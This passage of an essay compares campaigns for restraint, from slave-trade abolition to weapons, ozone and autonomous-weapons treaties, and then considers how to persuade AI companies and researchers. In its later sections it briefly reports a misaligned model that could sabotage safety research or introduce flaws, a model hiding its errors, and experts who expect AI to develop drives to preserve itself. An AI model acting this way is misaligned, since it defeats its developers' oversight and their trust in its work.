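Clarkson's predictions proved wrong. Kaufmann and Pape report that Britain's trade with Africa in other goods did not expand as abolitionists had hoped, that free workers did not produce sugar as cheaply as slaves, and that other countries took over the business Britain had left, as defenders of the trade had predicted. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

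Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor between 1975 and 1996, gave an average of 1 percent. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly from disease while serving off West Africa. Disputes over searching ships damaged relations with France and the United States.

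Most of the estimated cost comes from lost trade, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices, so the estimate depends largely on guesses about how British trade would otherwise have developed. Government spending on suppressing the slave trade comes to only 0.05 percent of national income, and the compensation Parliament paid to slave owners when it abolished slavery itself in 1833 adds 0.09 percent. The items in the estimate add up to 1.95 percent, but the stated total is 1.78 percent. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which the total may leave out.

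Britain kept paying to suppress the slave trade long after the prudential case for doing so had failed. In 1850 Parliament voted down a proposal to withdraw the ships that hunted slavers off West Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending these patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting them. This is some of the best evidence that moral reasons can outlast prudential ones, though national prestige and habit may also have sustained the patrols. The commitment had limits. Import duties had for years protected British sugar from cheaper sugar grown by slaves abroad, costing consumers at least £5 million a year, but Parliament equalised the duties in 1846.

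To explain why Britain sacrificed so much, Kaufmann and Pape emphasise the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who supplied most of the movement's money and organisation. They do not think that general sympathy for Africans explains it. Dissenters saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that also oppressed them at home. Many also believed that God would punish the whole country for slavery, so the price of sugar mattered little to them.

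Committed abolitionists held only about thirty seats in the Commons before 1807, and firm defenders of the West Indies held about as many, so the outcome depended on politicians who cared less about the issue. According to Kaufmann and Pape, many conservatives wanted to appear responsive to the public and found abolition easier to concede than reforming Parliament or giving Catholics equal rights. After 1832, when more men could vote, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties.

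The public's moral convictions had thus given politicians a prudential reason to act. An MP who was unmoved by descriptions of slave ships could still see the advantage of pleasing people who were moved by them. A campaign to limit AI could work the same way, by persuading voters on moral grounds and so giving legislators a selfish reason to support limits.

### Who heard which argument

Neither prudential nor moral arguments persuaded most British slave traders. Within days of the 1807 Act taking effect, traders were using tricks to evade it, according to History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade*, and in 1810 there were reports of British slavers sailing under foreign flags. The campaign worked by persuading other people to coerce the traders. It therefore offers little guidance on how to persuade an AI company's managers, but more on how to win support for a law that would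 bind them.

Huge numbers of people responded to the moral case within five years, but Parliament took nearly twenty to ban the trade, and it first accepted a partial ban on strategic grounds. This order has at least two possible explanations. The strategic argument may have broken the deadlock and left too little of the trade for its defenders to save. Or abolition may have been coming anyway because of the change of government, with the 1806 Act as a convenient first step. Parliament voted only once under those conditions, so nobody can check what would have happened without Stephen's argument.

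Two other countries abolished their slave trades at about the same time without a mass campaign. Denmark issued a ban in 1792, to take effect in 1803. According to Morgan, the trade mattered little to the Danish economy, and the government expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then pressure smaller countries. The United States passed its ban in March 1807, three weeks before Britain, and most Southern planters did not mind or even welcomed it. Britain had much more to lose and was the only one of the three where hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions.

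This might mean that moral pressure is most necessary when restraint is expensive. But three countries are too few to establish that, and the comparison leaves out failed campaigns, since all three countries banned the trade. The British record also cannot show what either argument would have achieved alone, because members of Parliament had heard both before they first voted on abolition.

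## Campaigns for treaties on weapons and ozone

The British abolitionists asked their country to give up a profitable trade. In the twentieth century, four campaigns asked governments and companies to give up a technology, as campaigners for limits on AI do now. The campaigns against biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals relied mainly on prudential arguments, while those against blinding lasers and landmines relied mainly on moral arguments about the suffering of victims. All four led to treaties. A fifth campaign, against autonomous weapons, began in 2013 and has not yet produced one.

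### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and by 1969 its arsenal included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. That spring, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the programme. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) reconstructs the debate that followed.

Scientists advising the White House argued that biological weapons had little military value. Their effects depended on the weather, and victims would take days to fall ill, so a commander could not rely on them in battle. The United States did not need them to deter a biological attack either, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

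Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, stressed the risk of proliferation. Biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear bombs, so by developing them, the United States would show poorer countries how to build a weapon that could kill on a similar scale, and would lose part of its own military advantage. The argument was stronger if the weapons worked well, because a country with a large nuclear arsenal would then lose more if they spread.

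Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep the programme. He said publicly that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", and, according to his speechwriter William Safire, said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. He kept the country's chemical weapons and its research on vaccines and other defences. He also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many critics at home objected to more than they did to biological weapons.

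The United States destroyed its stocks within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who helped run that programme, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

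If the advisers were right, the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever other countries did, because its nuclear weapons made them redundant. The same reasoning should have applied to the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, but Soviet leaders did not accept it. A prudential argument can therefore persuade one government and fail with another in much the same position. States still have not agreed on a way to check compliance. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly asked in 2024 for governments' views on whether an international agency for biological safety would be feasible.

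### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what a 50 percent cut in CFCs would cost the country and what it would gain. Cass Sunstein gives the figures, which run to the year 2165, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007):

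| Policy | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Other countries join a treaty | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimates are very uncertain because they cover almost two centuries and put a dollar value on every death. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the country would still have gained more than six dollars for every dollar it spent acting alone. Some of President Ronald Reagan's officials opposed a treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan's economic advisers, however, found like the agency that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and he supported deep cuts.

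The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. Around 1980 it stopped most of its research on substitutes because they would have cost more than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay extra while CFCs were legal. In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of international limits. It was willing to accept limits if its rivals did too, because a worldwide rule would create a market for the substitutes and bind its European competitors, who had escaped the American ban on CFCs in spray cans.

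Even then, DuPont would not promise to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

The company's motives are hard to separate. In the 1970s it had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Its executives may have felt bound by that promise, feared that breaking it would damage the company's reputation, or expected to make money from substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to stop making them for any of these reasons.

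The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer members' extra costs of complying. These rules changed the incentives of countries that the American calculation did not cover. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls.

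Some producers cheated, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. When emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

### Blinding lasers

An army can use lasers to measure distances, guide missiles and destroy the sensors on an enemy tank. The same beams can permanently blind a soldier who is looking through a sight. Some governments thought blinding soldiers was acceptable or even desirable, since it seemed better than killing them.

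Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding weapons in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the cause in 1989. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes the ICRC's approach. The ICRC held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions instead of publicly shaming governments. The main argument was that the weapons caused unnecessary suffering, because the injury was permanent and no prosthesis could restore sight. Supporters of a ban also warned that fear of blindness would increase combat stress, and that blinded veterans would strain medical and social services. A defence minister could accept both warnings out of concern for the country's own army and budget.

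The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one. Countries negotiated the ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that covers particular weapons in separate protocols. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The American side prevailed in a closed meeting, and in October 1995 the conference adopted the narrower ban.

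The ban has largely held, but governments gave up little by agreeing to it. They did so before armies had brought the weapons into regular use, and they kept their other military lasers. It is also the only modern weapons ban based on the principle of unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. A government could therefore support it both on humanitarian grounds and to protect its own troops.

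### Landmines

Giving up anti-personnel landmines was harder because armies had used them for more than a century and considered them indispensable. Campaigners had to persuade governments that a weapon they thought of as defensive was intolerable.

Three aid and human rights groups that had worked in mined countries started the movement against landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines followed in 1992 and eventually included more than a thousand organisations. Researchers published reports from field hospitals showing how many people mines injured. Campaigners displayed photographs of people who had lost limbs, published lists of governments that opposed a ban and won the support of Diana, Princess of Wales. Rosert and Sauer add that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". Campaigners who want to keep people's trust shouldn't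 risk doing the same.

Even this campaign used prudential arguments. It pointed out that mines kept farmers off their land and that survivors needed years of medical care. Studies also found that mines had little effect on who won a war. An officer who believed those studies could give up mines without thinking he was endangering his soldiers.

The parties to the CCW, who usually decide by consensus, agreed only to restrict mines, under a protocol with different rules for "smart" and "dumb" ones. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside the United Nations. Only states that supported a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority was enough. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, failed to weaken the text and did not sign. The talks took 14 months and ended in December 1997 with the Ottawa Treaty, a complete ban.

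The use, production and trade of mines fell sharply, even in some countries that had not joined, and teams have cleared millions of them. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, any moral conviction that had led some members to join was no longer enough to keep them in the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, arguing that their security did not allow them to give up a weapon that Russia still used.

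### Whether to call autonomous weapons indiscriminate

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A few already exist, such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a target, then destroys it. Supporters expect such weapons to need fewer personnel, strike more precisely and keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. Above all, they can react faster than a human operator.

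The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in 2013 and by 2020 included 160 organisations in 66 countries. Its most prominent argument came from the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. The laws of war require armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and the campaign argued that machines could not do so. Telling them apart depends on context and judgement, which programmers cannot easily turn into code.

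Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, agree that current machines lack this judgement but think the argument is a poor foundation for a ban. Sauer himself belongs to a committee of experts who oppose autonomous weapons. Their main objection is that better technology could make the argument obsolete. Suppose human operators wrongly hit civilians in 5 of every 100 strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 8. The argument then supports a ban, but if engineers reduce the weapon's errors to 2 in 100, it supports using the weapon. Technical progress can therefore undermine a moral argument as well as a prudential one.

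Rosert and Sauer also object that the argument seems to permit machines to kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. The argument could lead governments to settle for restricting the weapons to places where civilians are unlikely to be, such as areas of the high seas.

### Human dignity and its critics

Rosert and Sauer would make human dignity the main argument against autonomous weapons. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide to kill reduces the victim to a data point. Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, forbids treating people as objects in this way. The argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians, however accurate the machine is.

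Rosert and Sauer also expect the dignity argument to persuade the public, whose reaction to autonomous weapons is mostly instinctive. They cite surveys in which 55 percent of Americans opposed these weapons and 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. The surveys show that many people already object, but they don't show that talking about dignity persuades more people than talking about harm to civilians.

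Critics reply that dignity is too vague to support a law, because philosophers and lawyers use the word in several ways. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas, including "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair defence of using the word in a treaty, but lawyers have had decades to work out what the older terms mean in practice. A government that doesn't want a treaty could spend years disputing the definition of dignity.

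In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity but points out that other weapons do too. Neither a cruise missile nor an autonomous drone understands what it is doing. Proponents of the dignity argument must therefore explain why a death is less degrading when a human officer decides on it from hundreds of miles away, perhaps knowing the target only as a dot on a screen. Sharkey recommends combining several objections instead of relying on dignity alone, though she grants that appeals to dignity provoke a strong reaction that could help a campaign.

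Other critics say that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that who or what does the killing matters even more to the society responsible, because citizens may stop caring what their army does if no soldier has to live with the act. The second reply does not depend on whether this matters to the victims, but it predicts how societies will behave, so evidence could count against it.

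### The prudential case against autonomous weapons

Governments that are not persuaded by arguments about dignity may still worry about their own security. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a prudential case for limiting autonomous weapons, based on the risks of proliferation and escalation.

Campaigners expect autonomous weapons to spread quickly because the weapons need no rare material like enriched uranium, much of the technology has civilian uses, and anyone who obtains the software can copy it. A country that develops them first would have a short lead before facing the same weapons from rivals and armed groups.

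The escalation argument concerns a crisis in which two countries' autonomous systems operate close together. Neither side can test its software against the other's, so nobody knows how the two will interact. If one system mistakes a harmless movement or a faulty signal for an attack, it may fire within seconds, the other may fire back, and a battle could begin before any commander understands what has happened. Altmann and Sauer compare this to sudden stock market crashes caused by trading programs. Each side may also be tempted to strike first because waiting a few seconds could mean losing its weapons.

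Better target recognition would not remove this danger. Two systems that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could still start a war that neither government wanted. The prudential case may therefore outlast the argument that the weapons are indiscriminate.

But the speed that makes autonomous weapons dangerous also makes them attractive. A country that kept humans in control might avoid starting a war by accident, but it might also lose a war to a rival that did not. Like Alder in the race with Birch, it might prefer that both sides hold back but refuse to do so alone. When Meselson's argument about proliferation persuaded the American government, the government already had another way to deter a germ attack. Military powers have no obvious substitute for speed, so they need more assurance about what their rivals are doing.

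That assurance is hard to get because a remotely operated drone can look identical to an autonomous one, and a software update could make it autonomous after an inspection. Campaigners for limits on AI models have a similar problem, since nobody can measure a model's abilities from the outside as scientists measure CFCs in the air.

### Why the earlier campaigns are hard to copy

According to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign against autonomous weapons has no simple message about a familiar injury, such as "blinding is cruel" or "mines maim civilians." Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, and in 2020 campaigners had no photographs of victims. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps governments argue that it is too early to discuss them. Early opponents of laser weapons had the same trouble in the 1970s, when diplomats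 grouped lasers with other "future weapons" and gave priority to napalm.

An army can also add autonomy to almost any weapon and switch it on or off, so a treaty cannot simply list the weapons it bans. Rosert and Sauer therefore propose requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of weapons. This requirement would apply to tanks, drones and weapons not yet invented, though negotiators would have to agree on how much control is enough.

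Finally, Rosert and Sauer suggested that the campaign against autonomous weapons stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote, which they believed its rules allowed. The landmine campaign could leave the CCW because Canada was ready to lead and enough governments were ready to follow. In 2020 only 30 members of the CCW supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and none of the countries that had led earlier campaigns had taken charge.

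### The United Nations talks to the end of 2026

The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and support for new law has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). That December, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

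António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August the two organizations warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In September 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaign groups were already complaining that leading countries were stalling.

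The decisive meeting was a CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026. At the start, Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the agenda, so delegates had to work informally all week, according to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

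Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree about the outcome. Supporters first asked for negotiations on a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, they then accepted "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

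States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

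Campaigners had by then adopted much of what Rosert and Sauer had recommended. They spoke of moral limits, and Stop Killer Robots was calling for a law to ensure human control. Better wording probably could not have changed the result in Geneva, because a single government could block a decision. Despite the moral language, diplomats who supported a treaty gave up almost everything they had asked for so that Russia and the United States would stay in the agreement.

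Supporters may now follow the landmine campaign's example and seek a treaty outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that this would depend on the next two years of talks and on the majority's willingness to move. Such a treaty could pass without Russian or American consent but would not bind either country. It might still shame them into some restraint, as the Ottawa Treaty did with some governments that stayed out, but autonomous weapons are harder to recognise than mines and perhaps more valuable.

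### Comparing the five campaigns

| Campaign | Main argument | Cost of compliance | Ease of verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Prudential | Low for the United States, which had nuclear weapons | Hard, because defensive research can hide weapons work | The United States complied and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Ozone | Prudential | Moderate, since companies could develop substitutes | Fairly easy, because scientists can measure the gases in the air | Nearly complete phase-out |
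| Blinding lasers | Humanitarian | Low, since few armies relied on them | Moderate, because the injury is distinctive but a laser's purpose may be unclear | Largely held |
| Landmines | Humanitarian | Low for secure countries, high for those with hostile neighbours | Moderate, because use leaves evidence but armies can hide stocks | Sharp fall in use, with major powers outside and five European countries leaving |
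| Autonomous weapons | Humanitarian, with a prudential case about escalation | High for leading military powers | Very hard, because autonomy is a matter of software | No treaty by the end of 2026 |

The five cases in this table are too few to show whether both kinds of argument work when restraint requires little sacrifice, or whether verification matters more than either. The ozone treaty had a prudential argument, affordable substitutes, measurable emissions and payments to poorer countries, and any of these might explain its success. The table also lists only the main argument for each case, although the campaigns mixed moral and prudential arguments. Nixon used moral language to announce a decision that his advisers had defended on military grounds, and opponents of landmines also questioned their military value.

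The landmine campaign offers a slightly better comparison because governments with very different security problems heard the same argument. Canada could give up mines at little risk. Russia, China and India, which have long and disputed borders, did not join, and Finland and Poland left when they felt threatened. This suggests that the risk of giving up mines affected governments' decisions, though they also differed in how much they listened to campaigners.

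Campaigners may also choose their argument according to how much a government would lose by accepting limits. If it would lose little, they can truthfully say so, but if it would lose a lot, they may have only a moral argument left. This could make prudential arguments look more effective than they are, because campaigners would tend to use them in the easier cases.

Suppose there have been 100 campaigns for restraint, half asking for small sacrifices and half for large ones. Campaigns for small sacrifices succeed 80 percent of the time and those for large sacrifices 20 percent, whichever argument campaigners use. Campaigners use a prudential argument in 40 of the small-sacrifice campaigns and 10 of the large-sacrifice ones, and a moral argument in the rest. The prudential campaigns will succeed 34 times out of 50 and the moral ones 16 times out of 50. A historian who compared these totals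 would conclude that prudential arguments are twice as persuasive, even though the choice of argument made no difference.

The historical record is also fuller for campaigns that succeeded. Governments commemorate treaties, and scholars study how campaigners won them, but a campaign that fails early may leave only a few pamphlets. Rosert and Sauer chose to compare two successful bans, and acknowledge that their method cannot rank the causes of success. Pictures of victims, for example, appear to have helped the landmine campaign, but opponents of napalm had pictures of burned Vietnamese children and won only restrictions on incendiary weapons. The campaign against nuclear weapons described humanitarian horrors and won a treaty in 2017 that no nuclear-armed country has joined.

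The timing of a decision can provide evidence about motives that a comparison of outcomes cannot. DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, then agreed to stop later that month. The scientific evidence had changed in those weeks, but the moral argument against CFCs had not. That doesn't prove that the executives were thinking only of the company's interests, since the same evidence would have mattered to anyone who cared about skin cancer.

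## Making the case to AI companies and their researchers

DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs depended on a few executives, and an AI company's decision to delay a model would too. A campaigner needs to know who those people are, because founders, directors, investors and staff have different things to gain and lose from restraint.

### Who controls an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and had to explain who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors are therefore free to act on a moral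 argument, although their duty doesn't specify how much weight they must give it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the company divides power:

| Group | Power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, through a single share | Large shareholdings, of which each has pledged to give away 80 percent |
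| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9 percent of the vote | Their investment |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them | Their investment |
| Employees | Votes on a few matters | Their pay |

Campaigning among ordinary shareholders would achieve little here, because their votes could decide a matter only if the founders were deadlocked. In that case, the founders' share would follow the public vote.

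The founders are a better audience, but warnings about the share price may not move them much. Each owns about 240 million of the roughly 17 billion shares that Lichtenberg's figures imply, so together the seven own about a tenth of Anthropic. After the gifts they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent and keep 50.1 percent of the vote. Their remaining stake would still be worth a fortune, but people who plan to give away most of their money may care more about the company's influence and purpose.

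Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, so an argument about public safety may suit them better than one about profit. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

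There is little history to show whether such guardians can resist investors. According to Fortune's (2026) account of a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever given someone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. One of these arrangements failed badly, another has broken down once, and the third is Anthropic's.

### What the company stands to gain or lose

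Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost of a catastrophe.

Liability is a weaker prudential reason for care when an accident could do more damage than the company can pay for, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, but the company's is only $10 billion. If removing the danger would cost $20 billion, the company would be better off leaving it in place, and higher damages in court would not change that. Warnings about liability therefore work best for accidents the company would survive.

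A danger inside the company makes a better prudential argument. Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers', could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Much of the damage would fall on Anthropic, so even managers who cared only about the business would want to prevent it.

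Companies also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates had said this. Amodei has a stake in this account, since he founded Anthropic on the theory that its example would improve the industry. But it is plausible that researchers with moral preferences can make restraint prudent for an employer who lacks them, much as British voters gave politicians a selfish reason to oppose the slave trade.

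Companies' fear of losing the lead works against these arguments. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Telling Anthropic that slowing down on its own would be good for business contradicts what the company has told its investors.

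### Employees who raise moral issues at work

Employees who want their company to act on a social problem often make a business case for it. Scott Sonenshein found that they tend to emphasize the economic side and play down the moral one, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007). In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, including Sonenshein, tested whether employees are right to do this.

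Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes a survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom had raised a social issue with management. They reported the most success when they used moral language and tied the issue to the organisation's mission. In another survey, 88 employees described how they had argued for a cause, and their managers separately rated how persuasive they had been and how the organisation had responded. Managers committed more time and money when employees combined moral language with the mission than when they used economic language, or moral language by itself.

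Mayer and colleagues traced the effect to anticipated guilt. Managers who heard a moral argument that fitted their organization's mission expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, and that expectation explained their response better than any increased desire to help people.

In the experiment, the researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. Michigan Ross reports that the economic argument did better than the moral one. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered as they thought managers should, with profit in mind. In the paper's abstract, the researchers still count the experiment as support for moral language that fits the company's mission. Both accounts can be true if the economic argument beat a plain moral appeal but lost its advantage once the appeal mentioned the company's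 values. Either way, the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggested in the Harvard Business Review, where, according to the Center for Positive Organizations (2019), they used their article's title to advise readers to stress morals instead of the business case.

The surveys are also limited because employees may speak in moral terms mainly to managers they already expect to be sympathetic. If so, the managers' sympathy, rather than the moral language, would explain the employees' success.

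An AI company is in some ways a promising place to try this approach. Rice Business' *Cause And Effect* points out that a water utility will join a campaign for clean drinking water more readily than a paper mill will. Anthropic's legal purpose mentions responsible development, so a researcher who says "this release is not responsible" is appealing to the company's own mission. But the mission also calls for building advanced AI, so a colleague who wants to move faster can appeal to it too.

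The causes in the surveys included local charities, disaster relief and the treatment of women and minorities at work. A manager could support any of them without endangering the firm's main product, while a researcher who asks for a six-month delay may be asking the company to give up its lead. Executives may also feel less guilt when companies are racing each other, because they can reason that a rival will release a similar model anyway.

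### What researchers already believe

Campaigners who write for AI researchers have often asked whether to use technical or philosophical material. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot in which 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to the philosophical essays that many safety advocates admired. Participants rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it, but these ratings didn't measure whether a piece had changed their minds.

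Whether writing is technical or philosophical is separate from whether its argument is prudential or moral. A campaigner could use technical evidence, such as an experiment in which a model hides its errors, to argue either that the product will embarrass the company or that releasing it would wrong the people it harms. The pilot therefore suggests what kind of evidence to show researchers, but not which reason to give them for acting on it.

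In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, whose answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to agree that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

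Many of the experts did not know the safety literature. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Fifteen percent of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

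Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the link is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

Field also tested whether reading could change participants' opinions. Each was randomly assigned one of four passages: a sober summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay about several dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the passages' effects did not differ detectably. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed an effect as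 large as moral appeals usually have. Still, the result provides no evidence that one good article will persuade a sceptic.

Most of these experts (77 percent) already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 percent thought that people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have held both views. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. But in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander cites a much larger survey with a similar result. More than half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

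A campaigner who meets such people can spend less time on whether AI is dangerous and more on what they should do about it. Many of them had an answer by July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask their employers to stop.

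### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for increasingly capable models, once committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that some of the strictest measures, such as the highest levels of security, became recommendations for the whole industry.

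Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the danger depends on what every developer does. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

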